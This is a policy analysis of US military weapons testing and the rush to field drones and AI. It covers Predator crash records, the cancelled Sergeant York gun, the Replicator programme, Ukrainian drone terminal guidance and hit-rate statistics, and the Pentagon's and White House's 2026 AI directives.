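Many Predators crashed. The Pentagon acknowledged about 20 losses by early 2002, and an Air Force official said that most had occurred over enemy territory. *Flying Blind* (2001), an article in the political magazine CounterPunch, instead estimated that 17 of the first 50 had crashed in testing and that enemies had shot down another five. The news site AccessWDUN (2002) reported that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed in the previous six months. At that rate, and without replacements, the Air Force would have lost half its fleet in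 just over two and a half years. By Pentagon figures, the first model had 43 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, or about one for every 116 flights of 20 hours.

These losses were cheap by military standards. A Predator cost about $2.5 million, so 20 of them cost about $50 million. CounterPunch put the loss in the hundreds of millions, but it counted each Predator at $25 million, the price of a whole system of four aircraft and a ground station. No aircrew died in the crashes either. The Air Force officer Clark recalls that in June 1995 Americans watched anxiously as rescuers searched for an F-16 pilot shot down over Bosnia. In a briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists, Pentagon officials called drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some.

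The small fleet also limited the harm. The Air Force planned only 12 systems, and it could still use satellites and manned aircraft when a Predator could not fly. People controlled the aircraft and interpreted its video, and at first it carried no weapons, so a misleading picture could not hurt anyone unless a commander acted on it. Crashes were also impossible to overlook, so the Air Force had a rough measure of reliability even without tests.

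*Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) reports that engineers took three weeks to add a laser for guiding other aircraft's bombs. In 2001 the Air Force fired 16 Hellfire missiles from Predators at old tanks, and 12 hit. With so few shots, a true hit rate of only 52 per cent would produce at least 12 hits about one time in twenty. The Air Force called this work experimental, and DOT&E received no results from it. In November 2001 a CIA Predator fired Hellfires in an attack on an al-Qaeda compound near Kabul.

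Shooting at old tanks tests whether a missile hits what the operator aims at, but not whether operators can tell fighters from civilians on a video screen. Crash statistics don't capture those mistakes, because misidentifying a person doesn't damage the drone. Bad recommendations from targeting software wouldn't show up in crash statistics either, so the Predator's early record is a poor argument for fielding such software before testing it.

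The Air Force also failed to make full use of what it learned from early fielding. DOT&E found that assessments between 1995 and 2000 had identified many of the faults that reappeared in Nevada. Starting with a demonstration did not guarantee a good programme. The larger Global Hawk drone also began with one, but the Air Force then overlapped its development, testing and production. GAO (2006) reports serious cost, schedule and performance problems, and a 19 per cent cut in the number of aircraft planned.

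### A gun against Soviet helicopters

The Sergeant York, or M247, was a tank chassis with two 40-millimetre guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army wanted it to protect forces near the front line from Soviet helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The Army had only the older Vulcan gun and shoulder-fired missiles for that job. It planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for $4.04 billion and to have the first unit ready by October 1983, about six and a half years after the programme began (GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986)).

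To meet this date, the Army planned to start production while the contractor was still developing the gun, and to test it less than usual beforehand. It tried to limit the risk by requiring proven parts. Ford Aerospace, which won the contract in May 1981, used an existing tank chassis and a version of the F-16 fighter's radar, according to Defense Media Network. Making these parts work together in an unfamiliar role was much harder than the Army expected.

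The contract gave the Army three options to buy guns at a fixed price, each due on a set date regardless of test results. The Army exercised the first two, for 146 guns at a target price of about $789 million. Meanwhile, Ford had tried three times to show that its prototype was ready for a reliability test, and the Army's testers had judged it unfit. Ford and the Army's project manager then jointly directed some reliability tests, which was not normal practice (GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983)). GAO also found that Army data sheets on the programme left out some of the tests' limitations.

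GAO repeatedly urged caution, but the Pentagon replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money. Soviet helicopters explain why the Army wanted a new gun quickly, but the fixed prices better explain why it kept buying one that had not passed its tests. GAO's history mentions no Soviet advance that led the Army to postpone a test. Too little operational testing before production was also common at the time. GAO (1985) found it in all the major weapons it reviewed, including the B-1B bomber.

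The Army used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years. The rocket launcher was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no need to hit moving targets. The Army had also set aside time for a final operational test before full production.

### The disputed tests of 1985

A short test of the Sergeant York in the summer of 1984 was too small and unrealistic to be conclusive. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off further production until the Army had run better tests. DOT&E was still new and understaffed, and it had no permanent director until April 1985, according to GAO (1988). The gun's main operational test began that month.

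The Sergeant York met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, but the system that powered and moved it ran for only 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. Soldiers then used the gun in half-hour mock battles. The Army had decided to consider it effective if it reduced friendly losses to air attack by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the Vulcan. For example, if a force defended by Vulcans would have lost 100 vehicles, a force with Sergeant Yorks could lose 64 to 73 and the gun would still count as effective.

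The Army's evaluators disagreed about how to read the results. Its experimentation centre thought that the 51 valid battles were too few and too different to compare. It gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 occasions on which a Sergeant York could have engaged an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. Relying on these occasions made the sample look larger than it was, because occasions in the same battle were not independent. The Army's operational test agency went back to counting battles, excluded some in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The Army officially concluded that the Sergeant York was significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon later told GAO that the centre had taken only a quick early look, and that the final evaluators had more and better data.

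DOT&E studied the same test and agreed that the new gun was an improvement, but found that it did not adequately protect friendly forces. Helicopters attacked successfully from beyond its range, and it shot down too few of them. The Army also required the gun to be available 90 per cent of the time, but in the test it was available 64 per cent of the time at most. The Army's own estimate was 33 per cent when it included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

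The Army conceded that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters, but pointed out that they had attacked from beyond the range it had designed the gun for. This was a fair defence of the designers, but it didn't help the troops the gun was supposed to protect.

Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. The total cost was $1.8 billion, according to *M247 tank attacked more toilets than jets*, an article on the popular military site We Are The Mighty. Skipping tests had not saved time. When the programme was cancelled, the Army did not expect to have a unit ready before March 1987, more than three years late.

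### Writing the enemy into the test

| Compared with | Predator | Sergeant York |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Fell short on coverage, accuracy and reliability | Met 141 of 163 contract specifications, but was available too rarely |
| Earlier equipment | Sent live video where pictures had often been days old | Better than the Vulcan, by a disputed margin |
| The enemy | Often circled unnoticed over Afghanistan, but was vulnerable to air defences | Could not stop helicopters that attacked from beyond its range |

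In threat-based testing, testers model the simulated enemy on intelligence about a rival's weapons and tactics. The standard rises when the rival improves, even if the weapon stays the same. The Sergeant York's contract specifications could not adjust this way because they described a gun the Army had planned years earlier. Realistic opposition also exposes faults that other tests miss. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E found that testers could not have discovered about half of the new effectiveness problems without realistic combat conditions.

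This is a relative standard, and it counted against fielding the weapon. Helicopters that could still attack from a safe distance were using their own tactics effectively, so the gun did not provide overmatch. As in the earlier threshold example, the military needed more confidence in its system once the enemy could exploit a failure. But the comparison with Soviet helicopters was only part of the case for cancelling the gun. Weinberger also thought it improved too little on existing weapons to justify its cost, and its breakdowns would have been a serious problem against any enemy.

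No one tested the gun in a realistic battle until the programme's fourth year of production, so the test saved the Army from buying the remaining guns but not from paying for the first ones. Mock battles with the prototypes might have revealed the range problem before the first order, even if the guns were still too unreliable for a full test.

A weak enemy can make the same kind of standard too lenient. The Predator did well in Afghanistan partly because forces on the ground often failed to notice it. It was an easy target for air defences at the lower altitudes where its cameras worked best, so its success against the Taliban was little evidence of how it would fare against a country with modern missiles.

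Officials can also set the standard too low. After the cancellation, the Army looked for a replacement that was already in production or needed little development (GAO, 1988), and chose the Air Defense Antitank System. The new weapon met its requirements for response time and platoon performance, but GAO thought the Army might have set both too low. The system was also unreliable, and in August 1990 the Army postponed production for two years.

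## Fast fielding of drones: the US Replicator programme and Ukraine

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years to offset China's larger forces. The programme, called Replicator, drew on Ukraine's success with cheap drones against a bigger Russian army. Unlike the United States, which was preparing for a possible war, Ukraine was already fighting one as it fielded new drones.

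### A number and a date

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, set Replicator a goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months. In a speech reported in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, she said they would help the United States overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass". Like the Predator, the drones would be cheap enough to lose. According to The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Hicks also wanted them to keep working when radio links were weak or jammed, which requires some autonomy.

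Replicator was meant to give the US an advantage over China, partly through cost. The Pentagon hoped that China would have to stop each drone with a far more expensive interceptor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). But the public target was only a number of drones and a deadline.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the programme. Together with Hicks's staff, it asked the armed services which drones would matter most in a fight with China and which they could buy fastest (Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). The emphasis on speed favoured existing products. More than half of the 2,500 to 3,000 planned systems were to be the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone that the United States had already supplied to Ukraine. Speed may also have led the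 Pentagon to accept unproven systems elsewhere in the programme, since some were only concepts when it chose them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Responsible Statecraft.

The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off assembly lines when he left that summer (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, 2025). Allen considered the mission accomplished (Maher, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, 2025). That view is defensible if the goal was to sign contracts, but Hicks had promised to field the drones. Even 900 deliveries would have been only about a third of the plan.

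It is harder to find out whether the drones worked. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined how well the chosen systems met the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but it is classified, with no redacted version. Some members of Congress also struggled to get information. There is a case for secrecy, since an adversary could exploit a list of faults, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much realistic testing the drones went through before delivery.

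Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had achieved a more important aim, changing how the Pentagon buys modern weapons. That may be true, but supporters of a programme that misses its numerical target can nearly always say it changed the culture, and nobody had set a measure for that in advance.

### Software, production and money

The most visible failures came from software. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

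Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

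The Pentagon also had trouble finding software to coordinate drones from different manufacturers, according to Asia Times. Such coordination is difficult to test, because checking ten types of drone individually leaves 45 possible pairs untested, as well as all larger groups.

These accidents happened in tests, and the Pentagon rightly paused a contract in response. But BlackSea, which made one of the boats in the collision, was already building dozens a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. The Navy was buying boats while still testing them, the same concurrency as with the missile defence interceptors of 2004. The risk is smaller here because engineers can replace a boat's software without having to remove the boat from a silo, but a hull or engine control system that turns out to be unsuitable for autonomy is harder to replace.

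Production also caused delays, because some Replicator systems took too long to build in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. A later programme for small attack drones had similar difficulties in 2026. The Pentagon held a competition and placed orders with the makers of the eleven highest-scoring designs, but component shortages slowed deliveries. By early July, only Neros Technologies had delivered its full order, of 2,400 drones (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Some delay is unsurprising, since the programme was designed to create more demand than suppliers could meet so that they would expand. The Pentagon had at least compared the drones before ordering them, although a ranking does not show that even the best entrants are good enough.

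Cost also limited how many systems the Pentagon could buy. It sought about $1 billion over three fiscal years, and autonomous boats could cost as much as a few million dollars each. At $2 million each, the entire budget would have bought 500 boats, compared with 4,000 Ukrainian sea drones at about $250,000 each. Ukraine used its sea drones, most of which people control remotely, to neutralise Russia's Black Sea Fleet. American officials pointed to that success when they asked for swarms that could operate without human command. Ukraine's record was good evidence for cheap, remotely controlled boats, but it provided little evidence about whether the more ambitious American software would work.

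The Belfer Center described how moving drones into regular service also required changes to training, organisation and budgets. None of these accounts reports that officials cancelled a test because of a Chinese advance. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023), Bajak expected Replicator to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy. The first phase seems to have postponed many of those decisions, partly because it delivered so little and partly because it relied on munitions whose operators choose the target.

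### A command built for speed

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver (WJBC). Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, defended the original approach of trying many products, scaling up the good ones and finding others to fill the gaps. This approach is sensible for uncertain technology, provided that someone determines which products are good before they are scaled up.

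In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth drew the idea from Ukraine, which he thought showed the need for a system built to adapt rather than the merits of any one drone. A team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command, which is due to be in place by 1 October 2027.

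Hegseth took the name from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, which he said an outnumbered English army won with "a new technology — the longbow". English archers had already beaten the French with longbows at Crécy in 1346, so the weapon was well proven by 1415.

*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the first of the project's two stated measures of success is how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that can be scaled up, instead of "paperwork milestones". West and Strasiser added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". How this measure affects testing depends largely on whether they regard a test report as paperwork or as evidence that a solution works. If a drone reaches a unit in three weeks but takes another six months to make usable, the measured time should include those six months.

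The second measure, "winning the cost exchange", appears in the mission statement quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Reliability can matter a great deal if this means cost per hit. A $2,000 drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $13,300 per hit. If a $500 guidance module raised the rate to 45 per cent, the cost per hit would fall to about $5,600, so a commander using this measure would have good reason to test the module. But if the measure compares the price of the drone with the price of the missile that shoots it down, a drone that would have missed can score as well as one that would have hit. Neither calculation includes civilians hit by mistake.

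The Army set up its own command for autonomous systems at the same time. Adam Telle, its acting secretary, said the aim was to ensure that the Army "never enters a fair fight" (Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). McMaster had described overmatch in almost the same words in 2015. Officials used the language of overmatch while rushing to field these systems, but Hegseth and Telle also blamed bureaucracy. An official who thinks the Pentagon is too slow would want this reform whatever rival the US faced.

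Bringing buyers and fighters together should shorten the time between a failure and its repair. It also means that the people who judge a drone are the ones who chose it and whose success depends on fielding it quickly. The Pentagon can avoid this conflict of interest if operators report faults directly to engineers while DOT&E, its operational testing office, judges whether the evidence justifies a large order.

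### What a drone does after it loses its link

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view drones, or FPVs. The pilot wears goggles and steers by live video from a camera on the nose. The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, where Russian jammers are strongest and hills or trees block the signal as the drone descends. A pilot who loses the picture there will usually miss. Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, takes over the final approach:

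1. The pilot flies towards the target as usual, finds it on the video and places a box around it.
2. Software on the drone stores the appearance of that patch of the image and searches for the same patch in each new frame. Some versions also use a model trained on pictures of vehicles, which helps them find the target again if it turns or briefly disappears.
3. The software measures how far the target has drifted from its expected position in the image and adjusts the motors to correct this. If the target stays in the same direction while growing larger, the drone is on course to hit it.
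4. When the link fails, the drone continues on these calculations alone. The pilot can no longer change the target or call off the attack.

In a simple version of this technology, the pilot still chooses the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. A version whose software can pick a different vehicle after losing the first comes closer to being one.

Locking on early protects the drone from more of the jamming, but the target is then farther away and covers fewer pixels in the camera image. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a vehicle seven metres long covers about 16 pixels at 500 metres and 8 pixels at a kilometre. At that size, a truck can look much like a shed. Smoke, shadow or a row of similar vehicles can also make the tracker jump from one object to another, and nobody can correct it once the link is lost.

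### How units approve and update drones

Ukraine simplified its formal approval process for drones in 2023. A manufacturer demonstrates its drone on a test range, and the defence ministry checks the results and assigns a stock number so that the state can buy it. Brave1, a government body founded in 2023 to support defence start-ups, gives developers grants and connects them with military units. Units also fly drones from volunteers and their own workshops, which may reach the front with much less official scrutiny.

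The more demanding test comes afterwards, when a crew tries a few drones, tells the developer what went wrong, and gets new software or a different radio. If the change works, the crew orders more and other units hear about it. Developers can complete this cycle in weeks, and they have to, because Russian units change their jamming too. A formal operational test that took a year would measure performance against jammers that Russia had already replaced.

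In 2025 Brave1 opened an online market where units can choose their own equipment. They pay partly with points earned by submitting video of successful strikes, which officials check. This gives buying power to crews that get results and lets them avoid products that don't work. A bad drone from a well-connected manufacturer should sell less well there than under central procurement.

Ukraine adopted AI guidance gradually. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine bought in 2024. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon-funded contract to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. Even 33,000 was a small share of Ukrainian drone production, so pilots could continue to use ordinary drones if the new ones worked poorly.

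### Hit rates with and without guidance

In the best-known comparison, Bondar (2025) estimates that drones have a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation in the final approach. With autonomous navigation, a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her estimates draw on interviews with Ukrainian developers and officials, who know the drones well, but the developers have products to sell.

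Other evidence also points to a low initial hit rate for first-person-view (FPV) drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the crew's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who served on an FPV team for six months, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that commanders requested but the team could not fly because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

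The success rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. If 43 hits came from 100 flights, and those hits were 25 per cent of all requests, commanders must have asked for 172 missions, of which 72 never took off. Claims about terminal guidance have the same problem. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 before they get close enough to lock on, and scores 45 hits with the other 60. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 75 per cent success rate, even though only 45 per cent of the drones launched hit their targets.

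Units may also give new guidance modules to their best pilots or save them for easy targets such as parked vehicles. Drones with these modules can be compared with jammed radio drones, but also with the many drones that both armies now fly on long fibre-optic cables. Jammers cannot affect the cables, and the pilot's video keeps working until impact. A module that triples the hit rate of an ordinary FPV might add little to a drone on a cable, although the cable can snag and limits how the drone flies.

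A brigade could run a fairer comparison at little cost by installing modules in half of a batch of identical drones, assigning the drones to missions at random, and counting every launch. If guidance doubled the hit rate from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 flights with the module and 80 without would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Some Ukrainian unit or developer may well have done this privately. Terminal guidance seems likely to help considerably against jamming, but without published results from such a trial, the jump from 15 to 75 per cent is best read as what it achieves under good conditions.

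### Combat as a test

No American test range can fully reproduce combat against an enemy who is trying to win. Testers who simulate Russian jamming have to guess its frequencies and power, and their guesses soon go out of date. Combat also involves tired crews, mud and damaged batteries, which tests include only if someone plans for them. Products that look good in demonstrations can do badly under these conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. The Pentagon had chosen the Altius-600 for Replicator. Anduril described such failures as a normal part of developing weapons, and the American version may have been different, but this combat record should count for more than a contractor's demonstration.

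The record is often incomplete, though. An attack drone destroys itself when it works, and one that fails usually lies behind enemy lines, where its own side cannot examine it. Terminal guidance is especially hard to assess because it matters most after the link has failed, when the pilot has also lost video. The crew then needs a second drone overhead to see whether the first one hit. Without one, the crew guesses the result or leaves it unrecorded.

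Incentives also distort the record. Ukraine's points system rewards verified hits, so crews have more reason to save videos of successful strikes than to document drones that flew into trees. Officials can't check failures that nobody submits. This matters even more for attacks on the wrong target. If the picture disappears before impact, a crew may not know that its drone hit a civilian car, and a crew that does know may fear punishment. Such mistakes can therefore increase unnoticed while the count of destroyed vehicles rises.

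Results from Ukraine may also not apply in the Pacific. FPVs usually attack across a few kilometres or tens of kilometres of land, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have enough range for the region and can operate in its weather. An image tracker that works on trucks in Ukrainian fields may be worse at tracking small boats among waves, and China's jammers may differ from Russia's.

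Procedural lessons probably transfer best: expecting jamming, making software easy to update, and listening to operators. The United States can adopt these without assuming that a Ukrainian hit rate would hold near Taiwan. Hegseth's reading of Ukraine is sound in this respect, although adapting quickly is difficult in peacetime, when a military can't learn which changes it needs by fighting a real enemy.

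### A war in progress and a war in the forecast

Ukraine has a stronger reason to accept unproven weapons. In the earlier worked example, testing first was better unless war was very likely to begin before the test ended, but Ukraine was already at war. Waiting a year for better evidence meant fighting that year with drones known to fail most of the time. If a new guidance module failed, Ukraine usually lost no more than a cheap drone and the chance to hit a target.

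Some US officials feared a war over Taiwan as early as 2027, and weapons take years to build in quantity, so they had reason to start production before they were certain of everything. But they could still test in 2024 or 2025. They could also record every launch, retrieve failed drones and repeat a mission with one thing changed, all of which is very difficult at the front. After the Navy's accidents off California, for example, engineers had both boats, the video and the people involved, and could look for the cause without being under fire.

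Ukraine has much better evidence on whether a drone can hit a Russian vehicle through current jamming than the Pentagon has published for any Replicator system. Ukraine also fielded AI guidance gradually at first, putting it on a small fraction of its drones and leaving crews free to reject it. Neither country has published evidence that would justify confidence about rare mistakes, such as hitting a civilian vehicle. Ukraine flies enough drones to collect the thousands of observations needed, but they are useful only if another camera records where each drone lands and somebody counts the mistakes as carefully as the hits.

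## The Pentagon's AI directives of 2026

In 2026 the US government set out its pursuit of overmatch in AI in two written orders. Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon on 9 January, and Trump signed a memorandum for all national security agencies on 5 June. No known order from the Polaris, Oko or missile defence programmes told officials to test less because of a rival. Hegseth's strategy comes closer to such an order, although some of its wording is less clear than it first appears.

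### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The six-page strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In it, Hegseth starts seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months. One will develop AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Hegseth uses the word overmatch in a passage on software design, where he asks for systems whose parts the military can replace as fast as companies improve them.

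Hegseth goes furthest when he tells officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In that sense, he is accepting models that sometimes do the wrong thing. But he may have meant agreement between Pentagon offices. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a similar line from one of his January speeches follows a complaint about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. Accepting imperfect alignment in either sense would get AI into service sooner, but only the first lowers the standard for the model itself.

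His order to "eliminate blockers" is also ambiguous. He lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing and hiring, which he clearly wants more of, and this suggests he wants to remove obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. Testers who wait months for staff or range time would welcome help with those delays but worry that the order could be used to cut testing.

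He also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In the earlier example, fielding a system before a conclusive test made sense only if war was more than about 80 per cent likely to begin before the test ended. An official who follows this instruction in effect sets that probability at 100 per cent, whatever the intelligence agencies estimate.

Hegseth names no rival country in the public text of the strategy. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, and he attributes the pace of the race to American companies. A classified annex may contain more about rivals, but in the public text he blames the delay mostly on outdated information technology and bureaucracy. The strategy is therefore good evidence that talk of a race can accompany pressure on testing, but weaker evidence that a particular foreign advance caused that pressure.

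Hegseth creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive the law against full-rate production of a major weapon before DOT&E has reported. The Pentagon's own rules for testing autonomous weapons are not statutory, so on a literal reading the board could waive them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for setting up the board. His office also oversees standards for the developmental testing of autonomous weapons, so the same official is responsible for the quality of tests and for removing obstacles to fielding.

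### What officials have to count

Hegseth assigns most of the measurement to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy their systems, how long each cycle of improvement takes, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which projects receive future funding. The Pentagon will also review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy, which gives commanders a reason to include them.

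The strategy sets no measure of how often a system makes mistakes or how serious they are, and it does not specify how much evidence a project needs before deployment. It calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity", but these concern ideological bias in a model's answers. CDAO could define mission impact to include mistakes.

Suppose two programs search drone images for vehicles. The first handles 1,000 images a day and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, while the second handles 600 and gets 1 per cent wrong. The first scores higher on usage, and also on mission impact if that means the number of correct results, with 960 a day against 594. But it also makes 40 mistakes a day, against 6 for the second. Choosing the first program therefore brings 366 more correct results and 34 more mistakes each day, so it is the better choice only if a mistake does less than about 11 times as much harm as a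 correct result does good. That may well be true when the program counts parked lorries for a supply officer, but it is very unlikely to be true when the results are used to choose what to bomb.

Hegseth expects field experiments to show what works, with feedback from operators "within days not years". Ukrainian drone units have shown the value of fast feedback, which should reveal software that crashes, runs slowly or annoys its users. It is less likely to reveal mistakes that nobody notices, such as a wrong recommendation that a busy staff officer accepts. More use makes such mistakes harder to catch unless the Pentagon also pays people to check a sample of the results.

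### Thirty days from release to deployment

Hegseth wants the military to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He reasons that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a military that waits is using worse software than the public.

This is the strategy's best argument for moving quickly, because it concerns reliability as well as speed. If an old model gets 6 per cent of its document summaries wrong and a new one gets 3 per cent wrong, an office that produces 10,000 summaries a month would avoid 300 mistakes each month by switching. Delaying the switch for a three-month test would lead to 900 avoidable mistakes. Unless the new model has a rare and serious fault, the office should switch early and check the results as it goes.

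Thirty days is also enough for a good deal of testing. A team that ran 100 recorded scenarios a day would complete 3,000, just enough to meet the once-in-a-thousand standard from the earlier drone example if the model failed none of them. Computers can run far more than that, but a field test with soldiers, jamming and a simulated enemy takes much longer to arrange.

Updates also make AI weapons harder to test. If a field test takes 90 days and a company releases a new model every 60, a newer model will be available before the test ends. Engineers can reuse some of the evidence by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios and investigating every difference. This shows whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had, but not how it behaves in situations the scenarios leave out.

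Hegseth's 30-day rule isn't specific to weapons. It suits GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff, much better than a missile. But he wants the latest models "across all echelons", and the strategy includes no separate schedule for uses in which a mistake could kill someone.

Other officials make a more general case for speed. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of the Air Force soon adopted similar language in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in which Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader to "dismantle barriers" and calls the strategy's success essential to dominance in air and space. These officials explain why delay is harmful, but not which tests cause it. If paperwork took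 five months and testing took one, for example, an official could save a great deal of time without changing the tests.

### Overmatch and assurance in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, includes both the relative and absolute standards. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay, ensuring technological overmatch". It also orders them to make sure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to put it through testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

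The four qualities have definitions:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the conditions that the designers intended.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
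- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

None of these four definitions mentions an adversary's performance, so all are absolute standards. But Trump sets no failure rates, so officials have to decide what "as required" means for each system, and almost any system would count as reliable under a low requirement.

He also orders work on testing methods. The defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard TEVV methods for AI in national security. Officials would then review the methods and publish them "where appropriate". A plan for more computing power, due in 90 days, should include an AI test range if money is available. Agencies must also prioritise research on the four qualities. These orders could remedy a weakness, since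 the methods for testing many AI components are still immature, but they will do little for systems that the Pentagon fields before the methods and the range exist.

Commentators disagree about how much the June memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz finds more continuity than change between the June memorandum and the Biden memorandum it replaced. He thinks the main problem is whether anyone trusts the administration to carry out the responsible parts. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump made speed and safeguards joint requirements, but warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it".

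The text of the June memorandum supports Horowitz and Nguyen more than it supports the idea that Trump abandoned assurance. Agencies have to bring their policies into line with it, so Hegseth has little reason to read "imperfect alignment" as permission to field unreliable models. But Trump also orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who must show monthly progress on speed will help decide which barriers are unnecessary.

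Trump gives both foreign and domestic reasons for adopting AI faster. He accuses competitors of deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and previous American administrations of slowing adoption with bureaucracy and depending on single vendors. He also tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which would exist even without foreign rivals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds "surging demand" within the government as another reason.

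### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a Ukrainian drone with simple terminal guidance would count as one.

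The armed services have to test these weapons however they buy them, even if DOT&E doesn't oversee the programme. The process has four parts:

1. Testers check the hardware and software, and then run realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy that adapts. They also look for behaviour that nobody expected.
2. They confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that uses AI when new data comes in.
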